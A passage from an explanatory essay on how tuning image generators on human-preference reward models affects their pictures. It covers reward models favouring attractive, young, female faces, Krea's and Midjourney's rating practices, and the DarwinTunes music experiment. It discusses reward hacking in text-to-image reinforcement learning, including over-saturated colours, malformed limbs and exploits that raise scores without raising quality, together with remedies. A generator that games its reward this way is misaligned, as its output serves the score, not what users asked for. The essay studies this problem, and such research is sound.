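Mannering and colleagues then used the rankings to simulate a leaderboard, where generators gain or lose points each time people choose between two pictures. They took the less attractive real face and the more attractive generated face from each set, and had the real faces compete as one team against the generated faces. The generated faces finished about 124 points ahead on the Elo scale, which corresponds to winning about two contests in three.

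When the researchers reversed the selection, the real faces led by only about 12 points, but the gap in attractiveness was also smaller, at 10 points out of 100 instead of 34. Because the researchers chose the match-ups themselves, they present the simulation as showing a possible weakness of leaderboards. It doesn't measure how far attractive faces distort any existing ranking.

### The same preference in reward models

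To test reward models, the researchers took 100 portraits and used an editing program to strengthen or weaken 40 features one at a time, such as pale skin, a pointy nose or attractiveness. They then scored the resulting 16,000 pictures against the caption "a photo of a face".

| Reward model | Correlation of score with attractiveness | Rank among the 40 features |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | 1st |
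| PickScore | 0.64 | 1st |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | 1st |
| MPS | 0.49 | 1st |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | 4th |

Attractiveness was not among the top five features for CLIP, which matches pictures with text, or for the LAION aesthetic predictor, which scores how beautiful a picture looks. The researchers class both of these comparison programs as not trained on human preferences.

An edit meant to change only attractiveness may also change the lighting or sharpness, so the researchers used HPSv3 to score two collections of unedited photographs. The scores correlated moderately with attractiveness, at 0.35 in both collections, which accounts for about 12 per cent of the variation in scores.

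ImageReward's bias may be smaller because its raters were instructed to judge fidelity, harmlessness and how well the picture matched the text, while the other datasets put more weight on personal or aesthetic preference. This explanation fits the result from the ranking experiment, but the datasets also differ in other ways. A filter for near-unanimous votes, like the one used for HPSv3, wouldn't remove a preference that most raters share.

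In one example, the researchers compared an attractive face from Stable Diffusion v1.5, released in 2022, with an unattractive one from OpenAI's much newer GPT-Image-2. The Stable Diffusion face had misshapen irises and unnatural teeth, yet all four reward models they tried scored it higher.

### Why the climb needs no tired raters

The researchers tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 on HPSv2.1 and a face-only generator on PickScore. After each of three passes through the training data, they generated 5,000 pictures and used another program to estimate how attractive the faces were. Average estimated attractiveness rose for both generators. Faces also became younger and more often female, and the face-only generator often turned non-white faces white.

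Nobody rated anything during this training, and the frozen reward models gave an attractive face the same score at the end as at the start. The average rose because training gradually moves a generator towards what the reward model scores highly. In the earlier worked example, a frozen reward for stronger pictures likewise raised the mean by the same amount every round. A graph of such a rise plots progress through training, even though it looks like a graph of an audience demanding more each year.

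A second experiment shows this more clearly because it involved no training of the generator. It used ReNO, which raises the reward model's score by repeatedly adjusting the random noise from which a generator starts a picture. Although the prompt asked for "a photo of an unattractive face", 20 adjustments using HPSv2.1 made the faces more attractive. On a scale from 0 to 1, average attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 for the generator PixArt-α and from 0.49 to 0.69 for SDXL-Turbo.

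In a smaller test, the researchers made 300 faces from three prompts, which asked for an attractive face, an unattractive one or just a face. Attractiveness rose for all three prompts. According to a classifier, 61 faces changed from male to female and only 3 from female to male.

It isn't clear whether these faces have more arousal potential, because nobody measured it. A beautiful face may excite people because of what it means to them, which is one of Berlyne's sources of arousal. But the reward models also favoured oval, youthful faces, and a generator that makes every face young and regular may make them less novel and less complex.

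The increase in attractiveness may not all be over-optimization. People in the ranking experiment preferred attractive faces, so a generator that makes more of them is partly matching raters' preferences. The researchers didn't ask people to compare faces from before and after tuning, so the study can't show where over-optimization begins. But a generator that produces a beautiful face when asked for an unattractive one has clearly failed.

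As a remedy, the researchers fitted a correction that subtracts the effect of attractiveness from a reward model's score. For pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, it cut the correlation between HPSv3's score and attractiveness from 0.33 to 0.09. They did not tune a generator on the corrected scores, so they did not test whether the correction would stop faces from growing more attractive during tuning.

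### Exaggeration and loss of variety arrive together

*Avoiding mode collapse in diffusion models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning* (Barceló, Alcázar and Tobar, 2024) reports an earlier experiment that tuned a face generator on the LAION aesthetic predictor and compared 1,000 faces from before and after. The average score rose from 5.11 to 5.58, but the faces became less varied, clustering around the one that had scored highest before tuning.

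In *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured the effects of tuning at much higher scores. They tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 in rounds, using a limited number of scores from the same predictor. This resembles tuning on renewed ratings from a single rater who never gets bored. All the methods in the table penalize moving away from the base model. The prompt-fit column gives the ImageReward score, and the last column gives variety measured by DreamSim.

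| Method | Aesthetic score | Fit with prompt | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with penalty | 6.63 | −1.35 | 0.44 |
| SEIKO-UCB | 7.49 | −1.08 | 0.32 |
| SEIKO-Bootstrap | 7.80 | −1.69 | 0.24 |
| SQDF-UCB | 7.87 | 1.10 | 0.54 |
| SQDF-Bootstrap | 7.87 | 1.14 | 0.53 |

Among the three older methods, those with higher aesthetic scores produced less varied pictures. Kang and colleagues' method, SQDF, scored slightly higher than SEIKO-Bootstrap with about twice the variety, and its pictures still fitted their prompts. At each step, SQDF estimates what the half-finished picture will look like when complete and uses the predictor's response to that estimate to correct the step. It gives less weight to the earliest steps, where the estimate is least reliable, and stores earlier high-scoring and varied pictures to learn from again. Like the DRIFT result, this suggests that part of the loss of variety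 comes from the training method.

Reward models are most likely to misjudge exaggerated pictures, because few appear in their training data. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) therefore applies the usual penalty to only about 10 per cent of pictures, those that the reward model scores far higher than two other models do.

Applying the penalty everywhere seems mainly to delay shortcuts. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) compared runs with and without the penalty and found similar shortcuts once the runs had reached the same reward. With preference-based rewards, these shortcuts were often recurring styles, colours and visual templates.

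The kind of exaggeration depends on the reward. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) tuned a generator on HPS, a reward model from the same family as HPSv2.1, and got striking, over-saturated colours. When they rewarded it for including the requested objects, it made simpler scenes with the objects in the centre. Both versions produced duplicated limbs and other malformed shapes. HPS barely detects such faults. In 202 pairs of a well-formed picture and a malformed one, it gave the well-formed picture the higher score only 108 times.

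Even a reward for matching the text can make pictures garish. Neupane, Adhikari and colleagues (2026) report in *iADD* that two older tuning methods made pictures of "a dog washing dishes" more cartoonish and over-saturated as this reward rose. But in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) saw a drift towards photographic realism, even when the prompt asked for a cartoon. These changes look more like quirks of different scoring programs than the result of tired raters pushing generators towards more arousal, which one would expect to produce more similar changes.

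More data did not solve the problem. Ban and colleagues trained a reward model on about 5 million votes from Arena, a website where people compare pictures from two generators. When they used this model to tune the generator FLUX.2-dev, the reward score kept rising, but the quality of the pictures soon levelled off and then fell.

Their remedy combines the votes with checks on whether the picture follows the prompt. If a checker detects a known exploit, such as unrequested garbled text, the picture loses any bonus from the reward model. Avoiding the exploit adds nothing to the score, so the generator can't raise its score just by passing the check. With the full method, FLUX.2-dev gained 69 Elo points in blind votes on Arena. This is good evidence that people preferred the new pictures, although an attractive face may help win side-by-side votes like these.

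### Pictures judged side by side

Raters who choose between two pictures may reward more colour and detail than they would want in every picture, because they are in the position of a customer comparing televisions in a shop. Shops often set display televisions to their brightest and most vivid mode so that they stand out from the screens around them. At home, with no other screen beside it, the same setting can make a film look garish.

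Developers have good reasons to ask for comparisons anyway. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) points out that choosing between two items is easier than giving a score, avoids the problem that people use rating scales differently, and detects smaller differences. That same sensitivity could cause the exaggeration.

The best evidence for this comes from experiments on choice in general. Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, asked 249 students to imagine selling a book of poems they had written on campus. Students who compared several outcomes predicted a happiness of 3.3 out of 9 if they sold 80 copies, 6.3 for 160 and 8.5 for 240. Students who considered only one of these outcomes predicted 7.1, 7.6 and 7.9 respectively, differences small enough to be due to chance. Comparing the sales figures made the differences between them seem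 to matter much more.

The effect can lead people to choose what they enjoy less. In another experiment, 65 per cent of students chose recalling a failure while eating a large chocolate over recalling a success while eating a small one. But among students given only one of these combinations, those who recalled a success and ate the small chocolate were much happier.

Tuning could turn a small distortion of this kind into a large one. Suppose people score a vivid picture only 0.2 higher than a plain one when they see each alone, but 1 higher when they see both together. If β is 0.25 and the two pictures start out equally common, tuning on the separate scores would make the vivid picture about twice as common as the plain one. Tuning on the side-by-side scores would make it 55 times as common, as calculated earlier.

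Hsee and Zhang's findings may not apply here. They did not test pictures, and their theory predicts that comparison magnifies differences of degree, but not that people prefer the brighter item. They also found no such magnification for university grades, which students can easily judge without a comparison. If people can judge a face's attractiveness just as easily, comparison may exaggerate colour more than beauty. Mannering and colleagues had people judge quality only by ranking four faces together, so their results can't show whether it does.

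Reward models give mixed evidence. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025), a study of programs that fill in missing parts of pictures, reports that HPSv2 scores bright, detailed and vivid pictures higher, while PickScore scores dim, simple and muted ones higher. PickScore was trained on people's choices between two pictures, so if comparison always favoured the brighter picture, PickScore should score bright pictures higher too.

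Side-by-side voting could still produce a pattern that resembles escalation when ratings are renewed. If voters pick the more striking of two pictures, however striking pictures already are in general, a developer can win only by making pictures slightly more striking than those of competitors. Once rivals catch up, the same pressure applies again, and the average keeps rising even if every voter is new. Arena gives developers an incentive to compete this way, and at least 10 of the 18 open-weight generators that Mannering and colleagues found on its leaderboard in August 2026 had gone through preference tuning.

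To separate the effect of comparison from habituation, researchers could show the same vivid and plain pictures to people who have never used a generator. Some would rate both pictures together on a scale, and others would see and rate only one. If comparison is the cause, the vivid picture's advantage should be larger among people who see both, starting with the first pair. If habituation is the cause, the advantage should grow over months of use, even among people who rate one picture at a time.

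Existing Arena votes may provide part of the answer. Ban and colleagues used votes from April 2025 to June 2026, and if the records identify returning voters, researchers could check whether the same people came to favour more vivid pictures over that period. They would need to compare pairs with similar differences in vividness, because the available generators changed too.

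## Krea and Midjourney: image makers respond to complaints about a house style

Most of the tuned generators described so far learned from a fixed set of ratings. Companies that sell image generators come closer to using updated ratings, because their customers look at the results every day, complain about them and sometimes keep rating new ones. The ratings are private, but Krea and Midjourney have published a fair amount about how they collect and use people's choices.

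### The "AI look"

In July 2025, Krea and Black Forest Labs released an image generator called FLUX.1 Krea, which they promoted with the slogan 'No "AI look"' (The Decoder, *BFL and Krea release FLUX.1 Krea*, 2025). Krea used the term to mean waxy skin, heavily blurred backgrounds, soft textures and bland compositions. In *the rise of opinionated models*, Breunig (2025) describes the look as shiny and bright, and sees it in generators from Midjourney, Google and OpenAI.

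Krea blamed the way developers measure success. Popular benchmarks test whether a generator can follow an odd request or spell words correctly, and in Krea's view, developers who chased those scores neglected style. To judge beauty, they relied on a handful of scoring programs. LoraAI's *BFL & Krea Release Major Open-Source Image Model Focused on Ultra-Realistic Details*, a summary of Krea's account, notes that many of these programs are versions of CLIP and process images at only 224 by 224 pixels. Images that small show little skin texture, so the programs have little basis for scoring realistic skin above waxy skin.

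Krea singled out the LAION aesthetic predictor, which Kang and colleagues used as a reward, and found that it favours pictures of women, as well as blurred backgrounds, soft textures and brightness. Developers often use the predictor to choose training pictures, so its bias can get into a generator before anyone tunes the generator on ratings.

Krea's other explanation was that training averages different users' tastes. In its example, one user loves fashion photography and another prefers minimalist drawings. Tuning a generator on either person's choices alone could please that person, but pooling their choices produces one that satisfies neither. *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* (2025), a set of notes on Krea's findings, describes the typical compromise as symmetrical and soft, with little variety in colour.

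The tuning formula shows when this would happen. Suppose each user scores their own favourite style 1 and the other's favourite 0, and both score a soft, symmetrical style 0.6. The soft style has the highest average score, 0.6 against 0.5 for each favourite. If all three styles start out equally common and β is 0.25, tuning on the average makes the soft style about one and a half times as common as either favourite. Tuning on the first user's scores alone would make fashion photographs, that user's favourite, about five times as common as the soft style.

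But if both users gave the compromise only 0.4, each user's favourite would become more common than the compromise, and the generator would mostly produce either fashion or minimalism. Averaging therefore produces blandness only when a picture that nobody loves is still fairly acceptable to everyone. Soft, well-lit photographs may well meet that condition, which would make Krea's explanation plausible for them. It is less convincing for waxy skin, which is hardly a compromise between two tastes.

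### Tuning on one taste

To avoid the look, Krea wanted to start from a generator that nobody had tuned for appeal. Black Forest Labs supplied one called flux-dev-raw. It made worse pictures than the leading generators, but it could depict many subjects and styles, and its pictures ranged from crude to beautiful. The finished generator has 12 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, according to the model card in Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea*.

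Krea then narrowed that range on purpose. It first trained the generator on hand-picked pictures that met its own standards, along with some good pictures from its earlier model, Krea 1. Next it trained on people's choices between pictures, often over several rounds. The annotators knew the current model's strengths and weaknesses well, and Krea asked them to follow a clear artistic direction rather than represent the public's taste. It needed fewer than a million examples in all, and found that their quality mattered more than their number.

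Krea still thought large and varied datasets were useful for anatomy, legible text and following the prompt, where there is a right answer. It objected to pooling people's judgments only where they had good reasons to disagree.

Krea had decided what it wanted before the annotators started. Its several rounds of choices by people who knew the model therefore differ from renewed ratings, though they sound similar. If the pictures became grainier or less saturated with each round, they were moving towards the company's target, which could happen even if the annotators weren't bored.

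FLUX.1 Krea may also have swapped one house style for another. Black Forest Labs called the generator both "opinionated" and diverse, but a model that reflects one team's taste could easily produce less variety than the raw base. Neither company's account compares how much pictures from the same prompt differ. When Guo and colleagues asked for unpolished pictures, FLUX.1 Krea departed further from popular taste than Flux Dev, but this is better evidence that it follows instructions than that its pictures vary by default.

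Black Forest Labs reported that people rated FLUX.1 Krea above earlier open generators and about level with its own closed model, FLUX1.1 pro. That is a good result for a generator tuned to a narrow taste, but it doesn't suggest that the public had turned strongly against the older style.

Breunig compared FLUX.1 Krea with OpenAI's generator by having a chatbot describe three photographs and giving each description to both generators. OpenAI's pictures matched the descriptions more closely, but he preferred Krea's, which looked more like snapshots. OpenAI's portrait of a bearded man had the shiny skin and blurred background of the AI look, but the description included a soft, blurred background, so that part of the look came from the prompt. The comparison illustrates the complaint, but three pictures and one judge are little evidence of how common the problem is.

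### What Krea learned from its second model

In June 2026, Krea described a generator it had trained from scratch. *Krea 2 Technical Report* (Lee, Millon and colleagues) begins with the complaint that many generators have converged on a few default looks. Its account of the training suggests several causes, some of them unrelated to ratings.

One is the selection of training pictures. Scoring programs can mark down deliberate blur, as HPSv3 did, so Lee and colleagues used them only to remove very bad pictures. They also removed AI-generated pictures at this stage. They found that even a small proportion biased the generator's output, and they think synthetic pictures are easier to learn. If other developers are less strict, a glossy look could spread from one company's generator to another's through the training data, without any rater choosing it.

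Oversaturated colour seems to have appeared before preference tuning as well. After the main training, Krea trained the model on a small, hand-curated set of attractive pictures, and found this especially useful for correcting the high saturation and texture problems of earlier versions. Krea had not yet trained those versions on people's choices between pictures. Vivid colour in a finished generator is therefore poor evidence of what its raters preferred, unless the developer also shows pictures the model made before preference tuning.

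Krea began with a large set of synthetic comparisons, then did a final calibration using only human annotations. The annotators worked in-house and knew the model's quirks. They had presumably seen far more of its pictures than an ordinary customer, so they would also be among the first to tire of its usual style. If an annotator rejects a softly lit portrait, an outsider can't tell whether the annotator spotted a flaw or was tired of seeing similar portraits.

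Training on the annotators' choices caused a separate drift. The method rewards the model for widening the gap between how likely it is to produce the preferred picture and how likely it is to produce the rejected one. If training makes the preferred picture half as likely as before and the rejected one a tenth as likely, the ratio between them grows fivefold in favour of the preferred picture. The model is rewarded for this even though it now produces both pictures less often. The lost probability goes to other pictures, which the annotators may never have seen. Lee and colleagues observed this drift repeatedly, found that it eventually covered pictures in fine-grained artifacts, and changed the method to limit it. Someone who noticed only that each version had busier textures might have mistaken the drift for escalation.

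In the last main stage, Krea combined four rewards:

- a general beauty score, from a model trained on the preference data
- a check on whether the picture met each requirement in the prompt
- a score for rendering text
- a score for sound anatomy and structure

Lee and colleagues added the last one because rewarding only beauty and matching the prompt produced pictures that looked fine at a glance but had extra fingers or malformed limbs. General-purpose judging models often missed these faults, which people noticed easily.

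#### A house style in the prompt

The clearest case of homogenization at Krea came from its "prompt expander", a language model that fills in the details of a user's request. Krea trained it because people often type short requests, while the image generator works best with long descriptions. If a user types "a cat", the expander might add a windowsill, afternoon light and the style of a 1970s photograph.

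Krea first trained the expander on short requests paired with full descriptions. It then rewarded the expander for producing good pictures and for staying faithful to the request. Under this training, the expander tended to settle on a single safe style that scored well. If it adds the same afternoon light to every request for a cat, the pictures will look alike even if the image generator can draw many styles.

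Krea countered the pull towards sameness by rewarding visual differences among pictures in the same group. It tried gradually reducing this reward during training, but the pictures quickly grew less varied once the weight became too small, so it had to keep the reward on throughout. The reward held back that pull but didn't remove it, even late in training.

Complaints also influenced the expander. Krea's training prompts included earlier failures, drawn partly from internal downvotes and bug reports, and Krea kept examples of every known type of failure in the set. This is a sensible way to fix faults, but an irritating picture can then have more influence than many satisfactory ones that nobody mentions.

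### How Midjourney collects rankings

Midjourney, which sells subscriptions to its image generators, asks its users to rate images. Before releasing version 8, it invited them to "rating parties" on its website. Midjourney's *V8 Rating Party!* instructed them to pick the more beautiful of two pictures according to personal taste, or skip the pair. The pictures came from random prompts by other users.

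The first pictures were deliberately plain, and some were bad. Midjourney said that labelling junk was important and that the pictures didn't represent the coming model. Midjourney's *V8 Rating Party* described a later round as a move from learning what was bad to learning what was good. The final round showed strongly contrasting styles, to adjust the system that tailors pictures to each user. Version 7 had gone through a similar process.

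Users kept rating after the release. In *V8 Alpha*, its March 2026 announcement of a test version, Midjourney asked people to mark their new pictures as liked or disliked. After version 8.1 came out, the company wrote in *V8.1 Updates* that users' ratings were helping to improve 8.2, and it supplied a new set of pictures to rank. This is about as close to renewed ratings as any public account of a commercial generator gets, because people used one version, rated pictures and then received another version that their ratings had helped to shape.

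It is still a poor test of habituation. Midjourney does not explain how much weight the ratings have in training or which other changes it makes at the same time. The raters are also a selected group, because users who get bored with Midjourney can cancel their subscriptions, and later ratings then don't include their views.

Midjourney once gave users free computing time for ranking pictures. Midjourney's *Halting free-gpu rewards* explains that the company stopped after finding extensive automation and abuse, perhaps as much as half of the activity. It later brought back a reward of one hour a day for the 2,000 most active raters.

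If half the votes come from scripts that click at random, a picture that real users choose 80 per cent of the time gets 65 per cent of all votes, and the score gap in the standard reward model falls from about 1.4 to 0.6. Random clicks weaken the signal without favouring any style. People racing to get into the top 2,000 could do more harm, because they may click on whatever catches their eye first.

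The wording of the question has varied too. People at the rating parties were asked which picture was more beautiful, while users of Midjourney's *Complete Tasks* are asked for the picture that is most appealing and stands out. The experiments on musical complexity found that people can rank the same things differently when asked about beauty and about liking. A question about what stands out might favour bolder pictures from the first vote.

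### How the default style changed

The table gives Midjourney's own descriptions of its versions, mostly from *Legacy Features* and *Version*. The dates show when each version was the default, except in the last two rows, which give release dates.

| Version | Date | How Midjourney describes it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | February–April 2022 | very abstract and painterly |
| 2 | April–July 2022 | creative, colourful and painterly |
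| 3 | July–November 2022 | highly creative compositions, moderately coherent |
| 4 | December 2022–March 2023 | much better small details |
| 5 | March–May 2023 | more photographic, but may need longer prompts |
| 5.1 | May–June 2023 | stronger default style |
| 5.2 | June 2023–February 2024 | sharper, with better colour and contrast |
| 6 and 6.1 | February 2024–June 2025 | more coherent, with finer detail in 6.1 |
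| 7 | from June 2025 | richer textures, better bodies and hands |
| 8.1 | April 2026 | familiar style in the spirit of version 7 |
| 8.2 | July 2026 | more creative, bold and edgy |

These are a company's descriptions of its products, so they can't show how intense the pictures were. Even if they are accurate, they don't describe a steady rise in intensity. The early pictures were abstract partly because the generator couldn't make coherent ones. As it improved, the pictures became sharper and more detailed, which may raise arousal potential, but also less ambiguous, which lowers it.

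Midjourney weakened its default style in version 5 and strengthened it again in version 5.1. In an announcement quoted in *Midjourney 5.1* (Willison, 2023), the company called 5.1 more "opinionated (like V4)" than version 5 and much easier to use with short prompts. Version 5 had been the default for only about five weeks, so its difficulty with short prompts explains the change at least as well as boredom does.

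Version 8 went back and forth similarly. The test version came out in March 2026 with its default style unfinished. A month later, Midjourney's *V8.1 Alpha* promised a consistent and familiar look. That fits the mere exposure effect, since people may have missed the style they knew. In July, Midjourney's *Version 8.2* promised pictures that were "bold, sophisticated, edgy and fresh", and thanked users for the ratings that made the update possible.

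This last step is the best candidate for escalation in Midjourney's history. Users had rated pictures after months of using the version 8 series, and the next default was supposed to be bolder. But Midjourney published no measurements of boldness, and its staff may have chosen the new direction themselves. The update also reduced the number of low-quality pictures and improved personalization, so users could have been voting for better pictures that happened to be bolder.

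Users disagreed about the look of Midjourney's first version 8. Geeky Gadgets reported that some people found it visually flat or too literal, while Crosley (2026), in *Midjourney V8 Prompting*, thought it looked hyper-polished and that 8.1 toned this down. These comments support opposite conclusions about a trend, so they don't settle which way the style is changing.

Researchers could do better by running the same prompts through every old version Midjourney still offers, with personalization off. They could measure colour, contrast and detail, then have newcomers and long-term users compare the pictures without knowing which version made them.

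### A different default for each user

In 2024, Midjourney introduced personalization, partly to address the problem of averaged taste. A prompt leaves a lot unsaid, and the generator has to fill in the rest. According to Midjourney's *Personalization (--p)*, the generator normally does this with the "combined biases and preferences of our community". With personalization on, it uses the individual user's taste instead.

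When Midjourney launched personalization, users needed about 200 rankings or likes before it would work. They could then set its strength from 0 (off) to 1,000, with a default of 100. Version 7 was the first to turn personalization on by default, and users had to choose between 200 pairs of pictures before they could use it, according to The Decoder's *Midjourney launches v7 image model with draft mode for faster iteration*. Version 8.1 also requires a personal profile. Users who want less styling can switch to a "raw" setting.

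Personalization can increase variety across users while reducing it for each of them. In the earlier example, one user would get mostly fashion photographs and the other mostly minimalist drawings. The two sets would differ a lot, but each might be less varied than under a shared default. A researcher who pooled everyone's pictures could therefore report that homogenization had fallen even if individual users were getting bored with seeing similar pictures.

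Personalization could also hide escalation. A user who kept choosing slightly stranger pictures would gradually shift their own profile, while another user's profile might shift towards plainer ones, leaving the average unchanged. But a profile that its owner never updates works like a fixed set of ratings. Midjourney has said that profiles change subtly as people rate more pairs, but it hasn't published how they change over months of use.

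Users bored with a style can switch to another, which is quicker than rating hundreds of pairs. In September 2026, Midjourney began testing a sidebar that previews a prompt in many styles at once (Releasebot, *Midjourney Release Notes*, 2026). This makes it easy for individual users to change styles, but the rankings may miss much of their boredom, since someone who can replace a tiresome style with one click has less reason to vote against it.

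### Whether users tired of polish

A simple explanation for FLUX.1 Krea's success and the complaints about waxy skin is that people got tired of seeing so many glossy pictures and began to want grain and imperfection. That would be turnover, since the new style has less intense colour and lighting. A grainy snapshot may be novel to someone used to gloss, but so would any other change of style, so novelty alone doesn't show whether the change is escalation or turnover.

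The story may be true, but the evidence fits other explanations about as well. One is that the complaints come from an unusual group. Breunig points out that only a small number of enthusiasts and professionals put in the work to write prompts that avoid the AI look. These people see the most pictures and have the strongest opinions. Casual users who are happy with glossy pictures have no reason to write about them.

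Complaints also depend on which pictures people recognize as AI-generated. People may mistake a convincing AI snapshot for a real photograph but recognize a waxy portrait as AI. They would then conclude that AI pictures are waxy, even if most of the ones they had seen were not.

The story may also come from marketing. Krea sells an alternative to the default look, so it benefits from persuading people that the default is tiresome. It also promotes its second model as the most aesthetic open-source image model available, which is hard to reconcile with its view that taste is too personal for a single ranking. Krea's diagnosis may still be right, but a launch slogan is weak evidence of what the public wants.

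I think the strongest rival is better realism.

 

Waxy skin was always a fault in a picture meant to look like a photograph. People may have put up with it while generators still produced mangled hands and incoherent scenes, then noticed it once developers had fixed those bigger problems. In that case, their standards rose because better pictures became available, and someone who had never seen an AI-generated picture would also prefer natural skin.

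People may also dislike a glossy picture because of what they infer about its maker. Someone annoyed by an AI-generated poster for a local concert might think the organisers were unwilling to pay an artist. That person could enjoy the same picture if a painter had made it, and might object just as strongly to a grainy poster on learning that it was AI-generated. This irritation could lead designers to avoid the AI look even if nobody had tired of its appearance.

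An experiment could separate most of these explanations. Researchers could show people pairs of equally realistic portraits, one glossy and one grainy, and tell only half of the people that a generator made both. If people have tired of gloss, those who have seen the most AI-generated pictures should prefer grain more often than newcomers do, whether or not they know the source. If people like grainy pictures only for their realism, the grainy portrait should have no advantage, because both portraits have convincing skin. If people object to AI itself, learning the source should lower their ratings of both portraits. Researchers could then follow the same people for several weeks, as they have done with chatbot users, to see whether a preference for grain grows with exposure or was there from the start.

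## Music selected and tuned by listeners' ratings

Midjourney changes many things between versions, so outsiders can't isolate the effect of its users' ratings. DarwinTunes, a music experiment from a decade earlier, is much simpler. People rated short loops of computer-made sound on a website, and a program bred new loops from the ones they liked best. MacCallum, Mauch and colleagues (2012) report in *Evolution of music by public choice* that they ran it for 2,513 generations with 6,931 raters. People rated the new loops as they appeared, so the program received new ratings throughout the experiment.

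### How DarwinTunes bred music

A piece of computer code specified the sounds in each eight-second loop. According to New Atlas' *Winners in sonic experiment prosper and evolve, losers become extinct*, the researchers avoided familiar instruments such as piano and guitar because of their emotional and cultural associations. To get a starting population, they bred two random loops of simple tones, nicknamed Adam and Eve, for 100 generations without listeners.

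From then on, the program kept 100 loops and played them in random order. Listeners scored each loop on a five-point scale from "I can't stand it" to "I love it", without seeing anyone else's scores. Once 20 loops had scores, the program deleted the ten worst and paired up the ten best. Each pair had four offspring, which combined random parts of both parents' code with small random changes. The 20 offspring replaced the parents and the deleted loops, completing a generation.

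*On the origin of music by means of natural selection* (Imperial College London, 2012) describes a test of whether the music had improved. Listeners re-rated 2,000 loops, picked at random from the whole experiment, without knowing which generation each loop came from. Average appeal rose quickly for the first 500 to 600 generations and then levelled off. So did rhythmic complexity and chord clarity (roughly, how closely the notes match a recognisable chord).

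Listeners' choices seem to have caused the change. The researchers also bred loops without ratings, and by generation 100 the rated loops had much clearer chords and more complex rhythms than the unrated ones.

### Why the music stopped improving

MacCallum and colleagues investigated the standstill with the Price equation, which splits any evolutionary change into two parts. Let z be a loop's appeal, w its number of offspring divided by the average number, and d the difference between its offspring's average appeal and its own. The change in average appeal from one generation to the next is

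Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w × d)

The first term, the covariance between a loop's appeal and its number of offspring, measures the effect of listeners' choices. It is large when the most appealing loops have the most offspring. The second term, an average over all the loops, measures how much breeding raises or lowers appeal.

Suppose 20 loops have an average appeal of 3.0, and the ten that breed average 3.4. Listeners' choices add 0.4 to the average appeal. If offspring are on average 0.1 less appealing than their parents, the average rises by 0.3. If they are 0.4 less appealing, it doesn't rise, even though listeners are choosing just as well.

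The second situation is close to what MacCallum and colleagues found. Offspring had become worse at inheriting what made their parents appealing, though listeners' choices still mattered. Scientific American's *How Listeners Shape the Evolution of Music* gives two likely reasons. Mixing two loops can separate parts that work well together, and small random changes may easily spoil pleasant music. MacCallum told New Atlas that an offspring might, for example, inherit two basslines or two tunes.

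The researchers also estimated which combination of chord clarity and rhythmic complexity listeners would like best. The loops stalled before reaching it, when listeners would still have liked more of both.

### Too little listening for boredom

DarwinTunes could hardly have detected habituation. Inside Science reports 85,533 ratings in total, or about 12 per person, and twelve loops last less than two minutes. Some enthusiasts must have heard far more, but a typical rater heard too little to tire of anything except perhaps computer-made loops in general. In the earlier worked example, using new raters each round has the same effect as freezing the ratings, and DarwinTunes was close to that case.

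Some kinds of boredom would have had no effect on the music anyway, because the breeding rule gave offspring to the ten best loops in each batch of 20, however low their scores were. If every listener had grown bored and marked every loop down by a point, the same loops would have bred. Boredom could have affected the music only by changing the order of the loops so that stranger ones did better.

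The second round of ratings can't rule out escalation either. Listeners compared early and late loops under the same conditions, which is a good way to test for improvement. But if regular raters had come to want stranger music than newcomers do, the loops would have changed to suit the regulars, and the later judges might have found no further improvement even as the music escalated. That probably didn't happen here, because rhythmic complexity stopped rising at the same time as appeal.

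That plateau in complexity is weak evidence against habituation, though. The program was already failing to pass on the complexity that listeners liked, so the loops could not have become more complex even if listeners had come to want more. It would have been a better test to have frequent visitors and newcomers rate the same early and late loops.

### Melodies that people change themselves

Claidière, Kirby and Sperber (2012) object in *Effect of psychological bias separates cultural from biological evolution* that the computer changed the loops at random, whereas musicians change music in ways that suit their habits and memories. They cite experiments in which people learned an artificial language from one another, and it developed properties of real languages even though nobody selected the better versions. If music works the same way, part of any trend comes from the people who make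 it rather than the people who judge it.

In *Characterizing the Interaction of Cultural Evolution Mechanisms in Experimental Social Networks*, Marjieh, Anglada-Tort and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of choosing melodies from the effect of singing them. They arranged five-note melodies in networks of 49 positions. At each position, a person heard five melodies, chose one and sang it back, and a computer turned the singing into a melody for the next people to hear. In comparison runs, people were given a randomly picked melody to sing, or the computer replaced their singing with random errors of a similar size.

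Separate raters found the melodies more pleasant when people could choose, and more pleasant when people sang them than when the computer added the errors. Choice also helped one pattern of rises and falls spread from about 10 per cent of melodies to about 30 per cent in ten rounds. Raters found this pattern among the most pleasant, so its spread is a mild case of homogenization through shared taste.

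A network of seven tight groups of seven positions, with few links between the groups, kept a more even mix of patterns than the other two networks. That advantage disappeared when people could not choose. An audience divided into groups may therefore preserve variety that a single pooled audience would lose, although Motz's simulated artists did not form lasting groups.

These singers each sang only three melodies per network, so they had no time to get bored. Their choices can show how selection affects variety, but not whether bored listeners would have chosen differently.

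In *How constraints on editing affects cultural evolution*, Tchernichovski, Globerson and colleagues (2025) found that people who edit music can make it more complex than listeners want. In each chain, people took turns editing a 3.2-second tune built from three piano notes. After each edit, raters compared the old and new versions with each other or with tunes from other chains, and the version with more votes went to the next editor. In pilot tests, people tended to add too many notes, which made the tunes unpleasant.

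After 20 edits, the tunes were more pleasant when each editor could change at most three notes than when there was no limit. Professional musicians showed the same pattern in chains without voting. When they could make almost unlimited changes, their tunes started out well and then got worse. Musicians who removed more notes were more likely to improve a tune, while those who added many were less likely to.

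This supports MacCallum and colleagues' explanation, because large edits can break a tune much as mixing broke the loops in DarwinTunes. It also means that music can become denser over successive rounds because of how people edit it, though someone who heard only the finished tunes might conclude that listeners wanted denser music.

The finding does not hold for pictures. When people took turns drawing on a grid of pixels, larger changes produced more appealing images. Tchernichovski and colleagues suggest that most people can make a passable picture, while even a mediocre melody requires rhythm and pitch to fit together.

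#### Breeding composers instead of tunes

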